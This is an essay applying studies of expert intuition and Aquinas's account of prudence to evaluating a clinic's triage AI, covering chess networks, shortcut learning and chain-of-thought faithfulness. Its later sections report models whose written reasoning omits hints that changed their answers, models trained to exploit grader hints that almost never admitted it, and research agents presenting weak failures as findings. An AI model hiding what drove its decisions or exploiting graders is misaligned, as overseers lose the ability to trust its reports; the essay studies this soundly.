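The work began with the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's studies of chess. He found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but think of good moves instead of spending much of their time on bad ones. He also found that a master could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They used positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board. After five seconds' viewing, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. (Later experiments found that masters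 keep a small advantage even on random boards.)

Chase and Simon proposed that a chess master sees groups of pieces where a beginner sees single ones. Short-term memory holds only about five items, but for a master one item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces. They thought this rapid perception also brings good moves to mind, so that after years of practice a master "sees" a move that once took slow deduction.

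In a further test with nine new positions, the master recognized four of the actual games within a second. The master placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those four and 79% in the other five, so recognizing the game hardly helped. The master relied on familiar patterns, not the memory of a particular game. Similarly, a machine that learns from thousands of old cases needn't be looking up the answer to one of them. One master is a very small sample, though the results agreed closely with de Groot's.

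Herbert Simon stated the general theory in 1992. A situation provides a cue, the cue gives the expert access to something in memory, and that provides the answer. Intuition, he concluded, is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this view, a nurse who senses that a baby is gravely ill is doing much the same as a child who tells a dog from a cat. (Whether shrewdness is nothing more than recognition is another matter.)

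The psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied the commanders of fire crews, who have no time to list their options and weigh them. According to Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the commanders usually thought of only one course of action, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognized the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out in that building. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the action, and if that failed, they went on to the next most plausible one. This is an example of how a guess can be useful in taking counsel.

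### Two conditions for skill

Klein admired expert intuition, but Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how it fails. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, yet he remained as sure as before. When he and Klein wrote about intuition together, they expected to disagree but concluded that skilled intuition depends on the same two conditions.

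One condition for trusting a fast guess is a regular environment, in which the available cues are reliably related to what the guesser needs to know. A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses. By contrast, public information is unlikely to predict how a share will do, because if it did, the price would already reflect it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Skilled poker players lose many hands, but they choose bets that pay off over time.

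The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, through long practice with quick, clear feedback. If either condition fails, a correct intuition is luck. Kahneman and Klein add that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. Every hunch seemed to come true because he checked it by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

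A judge can check the clinic's program against the two conditions. Patients' messages often do contain signs of what is wrong, although the daughter can't report a symptom she hasn't noticed. It is less certain that the program had good feedback. If the developers trained it on how receptionists had sorted earlier messages, it learned what the receptionists thought, not what happened to the patients. If the receptionists had regularly booked patients with slow bleeds for Thursday, the program would have learned to do the same, and a test against their decisions would count those bookings as correct. The judge should ask where the "right answers" in the training data came from.

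The checklist needs some changes for machines. A network can practise in days on more cases than a nurse will meet in a lifetime, and it can use cues too weak for people to learn. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas and other mechanical methods, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein think mechanical methods do well in irregular environments because these methods pick up weak cues and apply them consistently, though they still often get the answer wrong. So a machine may deserve more trust than a person in such an environment, but still not very much.

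Skill also usually varies between tasks within the same job. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who may be expert with figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The judge should therefore go through the checklist separately for each kind of message, because the program may have processed thousands of requests for repeat prescriptions, with clear outcomes, but only a dozen messages about head injuries.

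### Chess without search

Chess meets both conditions unusually well. Almost everything relevant is on the board, and a strong program can quickly estimate how good any move is. Most chess programs search by trying out moves, possible replies and further moves, then comparing the resulting positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) examines how well a network can play without search.

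Researchers took the positions from 10 million chess games between people and had Stockfish, a leading program that searches ahead, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained networks with up to 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's estimate for any position and move. To choose a move, their program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It does not search through the opponent's possible replies.

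In fast games on the website Lichess, the largest network earned a rating of 2895 against people. On the usual scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three points out of four. The network also solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 puzzles, though only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data. The network had learned from Stockfish, but its training hadn't included the answers to most of these puzzles. In Aquinas's terms, it learned general knowledge from another and found the answer to the particular case by itself.

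Against other programs, however, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several explanations. People resign lost positions that programs play on, programs may punish small mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. The network also had help finishing games, because a good guess at every move doesn't necessarily produce a plan. It couldn't tell a quick win from a slow one if it rated both as near-certain, so it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its five best moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, the researchers let Stockfish choose among them.

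Newer networks are stronger and faster. When the best one in Monroe, Eilender and colleagues' *Chessformer* (2026) picks a move in a single pass, it has a rating of 2374, compared with the earlier network's 2299 on the same scale, and uses less than a fiftieth of the computation. When it evaluates every legal move, its rating rises to 2466.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) think researchers go beyond the evidence when they call this grandmaster strength, as they often do. Nobody has tested these networks in slow tournament games, and ratings from fast online games are well above those from play across a board. Miłosz and colleagues also found that a network can get better at puzzles while getting worse at full games. When they trained one further on puzzles alone, it made the largest gains on tactical puzzles in their study but lost roughly 260 rating points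 in play. Someone solving a puzzle knows there is a winning move to find, much as someone reading a tidy test case knows that something is at stake, but a player in a game gets no such hint.

Changing the environment shows the limits of such skill. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network on data that excluded certain unusual positions, such as boards with three white queens, then tested it on those positions and on stranger ones.

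| Type of position | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 56% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97% | 30% |
| Artificial boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90% | 2% |

The network's ability to follow the rules declined much less than its judgement. In whole games of Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, about 96% of its moves were also legal, but it came last in a tournament against five weak versions of a standard program. In the clinic, the program might answer an unfamiliar message with a reply that is polite, relevant and in the right format but medically wrong. A judge who checks only that the replies look normal won't notice when the program has gone beyond what it learned.

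Even in familiar chess, thinking ahead greatly improves on a fast guess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a network with a rating of 1,658 when the program plays its first choice and 3,251 when the network guides 100,000 searches per move, which take under five seconds. When the network that Miłosz and colleagues started from failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71% of the time, so a fire commander who rejected the first idea and went on to the next would have found it. If the clinic's program has a few spare seconds, the judge should ask why it doesn't use them to look beyond its first guess.

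### Right answers from the wrong cue

A network can have a regular environment and plenty of feedback and still learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't what makes that answer right. The best-known medical example comes from *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), in which Zech and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed the disease, compared with about 1% from the National Institutes of Health.

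A network trained on X-rays from two hospitals ranked a sick patient above a healthy one about 93% of the time on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only about 82% of the time on X-rays from a third. The researchers found that a network could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from marks such as the metal token that staff place in the corner of the image. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have put the sick patient first about 86% of the time on the two original sets.

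An invented example shows how a network can score so well without detecting any disease. Hospital A has 300 sick patients out of 1,000, and hospital B has 10 out of 1,000. A network reads only the hospital's mark on the X-ray, and gives every patient from A a high score and every patient from B a low one. The test pairs every sick patient with every healthy one and measures how often the sick patient has the higher score. A coin toss decides ties.

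| Sick patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 300 × 990 = 297,000 | 297,000 |
| A | A | 300 × 700 = 210,000 | 105,000 |
| B | B | 10 × 990 = 9,900 | 4,950 |
| B | A | 10 × 700 = 7,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 523,900 | 406,950 (78%) |

In the pooled data, the network ranks the sick patient higher 78% of the time. Within either hospital, it does so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, because all the patients in each hospital have the same score.

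A real network is more likely to combine the shortcut with some skill, and that combination is harder to detect. Suppose another network also uses some evidence from the lungs and ranks patients from the same hospital correctly 70% of the time, but always scores patients from A above those from B. It correctly ranks all 297,000 pairs in the top row, 70% of the 219,900 pairs from within one hospital, and none of the last 7,000, which comes to 86% overall. Someone who saw only this pooled figure would think the network much better at reading X-rays than it is.

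The hospital mark is a valid cue in Kahneman and Klein's sense, since a patient from A is thirty times as likely to be sick. The network also had thousands of cases and correct feedback to learn from. So the two conditions aren't enough unless the cue stays connected with the disease wherever people will use the network. The mark loses that connection once hospital B opens a ward for lung infections. It also fails Aristotle's requirement that the middle term be the cause, because the mark doesn't cause pneumonia.

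To detect such a shortcut, the judge should calculate the score separately within each hospital and test the network at a hospital that supplied no training data. The judge can also make a minimal pair by covering the mark or replacing it with the other hospital's. The clinic's messages may offer a similar shortcut. Perhaps people who write at three in the morning usually need urgent help, and the program has learned to treat the time as a sign of urgency. That would stop working if the clinic began inviting patients to book routine appointments overnight.

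Researchers have also looked for this fault by testing language models on altered medical questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues took multiple-choice exam questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the altered questions and kept the 68 for which this was now the right choice. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should still be able to rule out the remaining options. All six models did worse on the altered questions. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell by about 9 percentage points, while that of Llama 3.3 fell from about 81% to about 43%.

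The drop suggests that some of the original answers came from recognizing a familiar option. But the altered questions are also harder for a model that doesn't use shortcuts, because it has to reject every option instead of finding one that fits. Doctors might lose some marks too. The reasoning models lost the least, which fits either explanation.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues removed information instead of changing it. They gave models questions that should have been impossible to answer without a medical image, and left out the image. GPT-5 still scored well above the 20% expected from guessing, so it must have used something else, such as hints in the wording, the typical answer to similar questions, or a memory of the question itself. Both studies used models that are now out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still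 useful, and it could be applied to the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas by leaving out "Dallas" and checking whether the model still answers "Austin".

### Guessing when the evidence is incomplete

Exam questions have one right answer, but no one can be sure from the daughter's message what is wrong with her father. Medical schools use the script concordance test to examine how people handle this kind of uncertainty. Each question gives a description of a patient, a possible diagnosis and a new fact, and asks how the fact changes the likelihood of that diagnosis. The answers run from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). For example, the possible diagnosis might be that the father has a bleed, and the new fact might be that he was just as muddled last year with a urine infection.

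The marks depend on how a panel of experienced doctors answered. The panel's most popular answer gets one mark. Any other answer gets the number of doctors who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular one. Suppose six of ten doctors choose −1, three choose 0 and one chooses −2. A program that answers −1 gets one mark, and one that answers 0 gets half a mark. One that answers −2 has moved in the right direction but much too far, and gets a sixth of a mark.

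McCoy and colleagues gave 750 of these questions to ten language models in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (2025), and compared the models with medical students, doctors in training and experienced physicians. OpenAI's o3 did best with about 68%, followed by GPT-4o with about 64%. On several of the exams the models matched or beat the students, but they didn't do as well as the senior trainees or experienced physicians. Such models do much better on ordinary medical exams.

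The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. The models chose the ends of the scale too often, so they let single facts change their estimates too much. They also did badly when the new fact made no difference, and tended to argue that it was relevant. A program with this fault would find links between unrelated facts, which is a kind of counterfeit shrewdness. It might, for example, connect the father's confusion with the Thursday appointment.

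Overconfidence of this sort differs slightly from poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The script concordance test can't measure that, because it compares answers with a panel's opinions rather than with what was actually wrong with the patient. It also favors caution, since a candidate can avoid some bad scores by never choosing −2 or +2. The judge at the clinic can measure calibration directly by having the program estimate the probability of a bleed in each of several hundred past cases, then comparing these estimates with the scans. If the program gives each patient in a group a 90% chance of a bleed and only half of them have one, the clinic might still use it to decide whom to call first, but nobody should take its percentages at face value.

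### Choosing the next experiment

Choosing an experiment means making a conjecture about something nobody knows yet, so a model can't have memorized the answer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do this on eight new, open-ended problems in AI research, in areas such as choosing training data for a language model. The model described an experiment in words, and a separate AI program wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model then decided what to try next, until it had used 40 hours on one powerful chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

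Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts (95% interval, 1.15 to 4.37). This is strong evidence that a model can make accurate conjectures about what is worth trying. It isn't evidence of quickness, because the models could reason as long as they liked between experiments, and an earlier model, Opus 5.0, did better when it reasoned more.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by having models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each experiment and the results that came before it. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on the researchers' scale, and chance variation in the results means that no forecaster could get much below 0.21. The newest models had closed about half of that gap. They can therefore often predict roughly how an experiment will turn out, but much can still be learned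 only by running it.

Models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This is poor calibration in practice, because a model that mistakes a lucky run for a real improvement will base its next guess on it.

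The researchers sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some followed known recipes, some combined published methods, and a few modified a published method. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so this result doesn't show that models can't invent. With one chip and 40 hours, combining known methods was evidently the sensible choice.

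The eight problems also suited Kahneman and Klein's conditions very well, since each came with a fast and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the best experts to 0.54 times. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scores, so 0.54 isn't a fair comparison with people. But a drop is what we would expect if quick feedback mattered.

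Models do less well at choosing which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with their preferences 60% of the time, while the estimated agreement among people was 77%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from language models with the research that people went on to publish. The proposals fell well short of the human choices, and generating up to 17 times as many didn't close the gap.

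These results don't contradict *TasteVal*, because choosing an experiment for a given problem is a different skill from choosing the problem. The scoring also differed, since Jaffe and Sherburn used the results of running the experiments, while the other two tests used what people preferred or chose to do. A model that disagrees with experienced researchers may have poor judgement, or its choice may reflect something they missed. To find out which, somebody would have to carry out some of the projects that the model favoured and the researchers rejected.

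## What reason requires and how to test it

Once the nurse has guessed that the man may have a bleed, she still has to work out what follows from it for him today and what to do. She needs the part of prudence that Aquinas calls "reason", which he discusses in question 49, article 5, immediately after shrewdness.

Aquinas argues that a prudent person must take good counsel, and that counsel is an inquiry that moves from some things to others. This is the work of reason, so a prudent person must reason well.

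One objection to counting reason as a part of prudence is that prudence is a quality that reason has, and whatever has a quality can't be a part of it. Aquinas replies that "reason" here means the good use of the power of reasoning, not the power itself. Nearly everyone has the power, but a receptionist who thinks "he's muddled, muddled people need rest, so he should rest until Thursday" uses it badly. Similarly, a high score on a reasoning exam shows at most that a program has something like the power. The clinic needs to know how well the program uses it on patients' messages.

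### Why uncertain matters need reasoning most

Another objection is that every intellectual virtue uses reason, especially wisdom and science, which demonstrate their conclusions. If reason is a part of any virtue, it should be a part of those two. Aquinas replies by explaining where reasoning gets its certainty and why anyone needs to reason.

Reason gets its certainty from understanding. Inference can preserve the certainty of its starting points but can't increase it, which is why longer reasoning did little to correct models' misreadings of pictures.

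According to Aquinas, people need to reason because they can't understand everything at once. He says that God and the angels grasp the truth "by their simple insight" and never have to work anything out. Since reasoning is a remedy for a weakness, a judge has no grounds for giving a program extra marks just because it wrote a page before answering.

Particular actions are especially hard to grasp at a glance, because they vary so much and could turn out otherwise. Aquinas contrasts them with matters of art, which are more fixed. Nobody deliberates about how to write the letters of the alphabet, an example he takes from Aristotle. He thinks prudence needs good reasoning most, even though reasoning is more certain in some other intellectual virtues, because a prudent person has to apply universal principles to particulars that are "various and uncertain".

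Aquinas evidently isn't counting steps, since a mathematician may need thousands where the nurse needs two premises. However long the mathematician's argument is, fixed rules determine whether each step is allowed, but the nurse has no rule for deciding which principle the father's case falls under, or whether some detail in the message makes it an exception.

### One power with two acts

The remaining objection is that understanding and reason are the same power, so a list of the parts of prudence shouldn't include both. Aquinas agrees that they are one power but says that they take their names from different acts. Understanding is named for penetrating deeply into a truth, and reason for inquiring and moving from one thing to another. (The English translation then calls each of them a part of "reason". This is a slip, because the Latin has "prudence".)

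In the First Part of the *Summa*, question 79, article 8, Aquinas compares reasoning to movement and understanding to rest. Just as the same nature carries a body to its place and keeps it there, we use one power both to reach a truth and to hold it.

The understanding that belongs to prudence is a judgement of the inner sense, which is a different power from the intellect. But the inner sense has the same two acts as the intellect, since it can judge a particular outright or move from one particular to another. A judge therefore needn't look for a separate reasoning component inside a machine, and can instead assess whether the machine moves well from what it has grasped to what someone should do.

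When a program gives written reasoning with its decision, the judge can break this into three questions:

- Does the conclusion follow from the premises?
- Did the written steps produce the conclusion?
- Does the general principle fit this case?

Aquinas doesn't set out this test, but each question has a basis in his article. Counsel moves from one thing to another, so the move has to be sound. By reason he means the use of the power of reasoning, and steps that had no effect on the decision weren't used to reach it. He also says that prudence needs reasoning to apply universals rightly to particulars.

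### Does the conclusion follow?

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that machines can reach conclusions that follow from their premises. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's model, Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released the proof only as code. The code is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

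The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted its statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes another check, which found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. The theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms.

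We can therefore be about as certain as anyone could be that this proof's conclusion follows. The proof is also excellent evidence that a machine can help build an extremely long argument without a false step. It doesn't show how much of the planning the machine did, since Alpöge guided the work for months. A proof can also be correct without people being able to follow it. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers already has 265 pages, and it still takes thirteen hypotheses from the Lean code without proving them.

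But all this concerns necessary matters. The primes can't be distributed any other way, and no later news can spoil the proof as the bomb spoiled the plan to take the train. The mathematicians also knew exactly which statement they had to prove. The daughter does ask a question, about Thursday, but her message doesn't state the conclusion that the reasoning has to reach.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and how it performs on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment that Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and $3,000 of model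 use for each. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. Among other things, the reviewers complained that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets that were too weak to settle anything, then presented the failures as findings. Dozens of rounds of automated review identified many of the same faults and never produced a recommendation to accept, but the agents added caveats and carried on.

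This is a telling failure of inference in an uncertain matter, because a negative result means little unless the test could have produced a positive one. But there were only two papers, the graders knew that a machine had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Stronger models have appeared since, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human attempts at choosing experiments in *TasteVal*, where each problem had a score to improve. That contrast fits the gap Kapoor and colleagues describe. Showing that the gap is growing takes repeated tests, which they plan to run.

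Their distinction differs slightly from Aquinas's. Whether the father has a bleed is contingent, but a scan can settle it within hours. A clinic can therefore check many of its program's conclusions even though none of them is necessarily true. The scan can't settle whether sending him to hospital was right on the evidence available at the time. To decide that, the judge has to read the argument and ask whether someone who accepted all its premises, and knew everything else in the message, would still have a good reason to reject the conclusion.

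### Did the written steps produce the answer?

A sound argument can accompany a correct result without being the basis for it. Torres mentions the work of Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who in October 2026 examined a result OpenAI had announced about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They showed that the Lean proof released with the result does not correspond to the written proof, so a successful computer check of the Lean proof does not show whether the written one is right.

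The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer raises a similar doubt. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they combined to guide the decision. By this standard, an explanation that leaves out one of these factors is unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true.

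The usual test is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Young (2026) summarizes and extends in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice exam questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. When further training had rewarded a model for exploiting hints, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

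Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as an influence if the model switched to the hinted answer. This happened in 10,276 cases with hints in words. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

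| What the hint said | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

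Young's overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed or the judging was more generous. A different judging method raised the overall rate to 82.6%. These percentages depend too much on the method to give a general estimate of how often written reasoning can be trusted, but they show that a factor can regularly change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

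For a clinic, the lowest rates are the most worrying, because patients' messages are full of other people's opinions and references to earlier advice. Young also searched the reasoning and the final answers for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. The measure is rough, but a judge who reads only the reply sent to the patient will miss a good deal.

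Planted hints are artificial, and a model might handle ordinary questions more faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without any hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suppressed ideas inside a model that it used both in its written reasoning and when answering directly. They found that some ideas that affected the answer never appeared in the text.

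Another method is to tamper with the reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) used questions that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, had answered correctly in several written steps. The researchers put a mistake into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue from there. The mistake led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge exams and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. The kind of mistake explained little of the difference, since with wrong numbers alone the rate still rose from about 4% on the easy mathematics to 64.5% on hard arithmetic.

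Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks and depends on it for hard ones. This is close to what Aquinas says about the need for reason, since the written steps matter most where the model can't get the answer without them. But the low figure for easy questions may not be a fault. Someone who finds a wrong number in their notes and still gets the right total may have ignored the notes or noticed the mistake, and the researchers couldn't reliably tell which the model had done. A model that followed every planted mistake to a wrong answer would get a perfect score on this test despite reasoning badly.

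A reader also can't easily tell from the text which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each point in their reasoning on mathematics problems and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one example, two sentences in which the model suspected an error looked equally important, but one changed nothing, while the other led the model to find a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the reasoning could only partly identify the important steps.

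Du and colleagues also found that better performance came mostly from responses that were likely to be right from the first step. With long reasoning switched on, the share of such responses rose from 24% to 61% for their smallest model. They take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. Their method doesn't establish that, because the restarted model still writes the rest of its reasoning and could solve the problem there, just as a good accountant who is likely to add up a column correctly still has to do the addition.

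A judge also cannot infer faithful reasoning from a correct answer. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between faithfulness and correctness across models and sets of questions, so the judge has to test them separately.

### Does the principle fit the case?

A valid argument can be the actual basis for a decision and still apply the wrong principle. The receptionist who told the muddled man to rest may have reasoned this way. Researchers can learn little about this fault from mathematics, so they have turned to moral dilemmas, where several conclusions may be defensible and the quality of the reasoning matters more than the verdict.

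The largest such test is *MoReBench* (2025), which has 1,000 cases from areas such as healthcare, business and family life. A team of 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for them, at least 20 per case. Each criterion describes one thing that good reasoning about the case should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model then checks a model's written reasoning against these criteria. To check whether the criteria favoured one verdict, the researchers had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

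The 14 models in the main comparison met, on average, 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those for "logical process", the test's term for explaining how the different considerations in a case bear on one another. Of the things the test measures, this is the closest to fitting principles to particulars. In one case, about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to see that students who relied on the tutor might stop thinking for themselves and so do worse in the next tournament. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, made the connection. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning consisted partly of a resolution to give a balanced analysis using several ethical frameworks, which could be said of any dilemma and does not help settle this one.

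The score of 48% is better than it sounds, since even the experts' good arguments scored well below 100%. The models are also more than a year old. More interestingly, scores on *MoReBench* had no clear relation to scores on tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. This agrees with Aquinas's view that a person can excel at science yet lack the ability to reason about action. But with only 14 models, even a fairly strong relation might not show up. The scoring also favored longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention considerations on the list without necessarily using them.

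Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tested whether models adapt their moral reasoning to the case. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including one about whether a doctor should tell a patient the truth, and sorted over 600 responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. These run from avoiding punishment, through obeying rules, to following universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell in the top two stages, where the researchers place roughly 20% of human adults. The average stage ranged only from 5.28 to 5.61 across the dilemmas.

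Kasat and colleagues conclude that the models produce a fixed style of moral talk, whatever the problem. That goes too far, because a stage is a very broad category. Two arguments that both appeal to human dignity can depend on entirely different facts. Their other result bears more directly on the use of reasons. Some models, among them GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a lower stage better. The largest reasoning models did this least. (It is debatable whether an action can belong to a stage, since people may do the same thing for very different reasons.)

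A newer approach grades the steps in the reasoning. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies each point where a model shifts from one ethical framework to another, such as from duties to consequences, and has a second model judge whether the shift is logically justified. This could catch a program that changes its principle halfway through to reach a convenient answer, but not one that consistently applies a principle that doesn't fit the case.

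### Testing the advice to the daughter

Suppose the clinic's program writes that the father's new blood thinner makes an otherwise minor fall an emergency and that his confusion may be a sign of bleeding inside the skull. It then tells the daughter to call an ambulance.

To check whether the conclusion follows, the judge sets the argument out as the syllogism about a possible bleed. The written reasoning gives good grounds for the minor premise, so the advice follows. The judge should also look for conclusions that go further than the premises. If the program adds that the man should stop taking the tablets for good, that doesn't follow. A possible bleed is a reason to stop, but he takes them to prevent clots, and the argument doesn't compare the two dangers.

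To check whether the written steps produced the advice, the judge can use a test described in *Position* (2026). The judge changes whatever the reasoning called decisive and sees whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Here the reasoning called the blood thinner decisive and treated the fall as minor without it. If the judge removes it and the program still sends an ambulance, the blood thinner did not decide the matter as the reasoning claimed. The advice may still be sound, because the man's confusion after a fall is urgent anyway.

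The judge can also plant a hint. In 200 urgent messages that the program handles correctly, the judge adds a line such as "my brother's a paramedic and thinks he's just tired". If the program now recommends rest in 30 of them, and its reasoning mentions the brother in 15 of those 30, the faithfulness rate is 50%. Some of the changes may be due to chance, so the judge should also resubmit the original 200 messages unchanged. If the program recommends rest in 6 of them, the hint probably caused only about 24 of the 30 changes. If all 15 mentions belong to those 24, the rate is about 63%. A more urgent problem for the clinic than faithfulness is that a relative's opinion changed the advice in roughly one message in eight.

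To check whether the principle fits, the judge keeps the danger and the principle the same but changes the circumstances so that the principle requires a different action. Suppose the daughter adds that she is writing from the emergency department's waiting room, where her father has been sitting for an hour. He still needs emergency care at once, but calling an ambulance no longer makes sense. She should go to the desk and say that he takes a blood thinner, hit the floor on Sunday and is getting confused. A program that has only learned to attach "call an ambulance" to such cases will fail this test, even if it identified the danger and the possible bleed.

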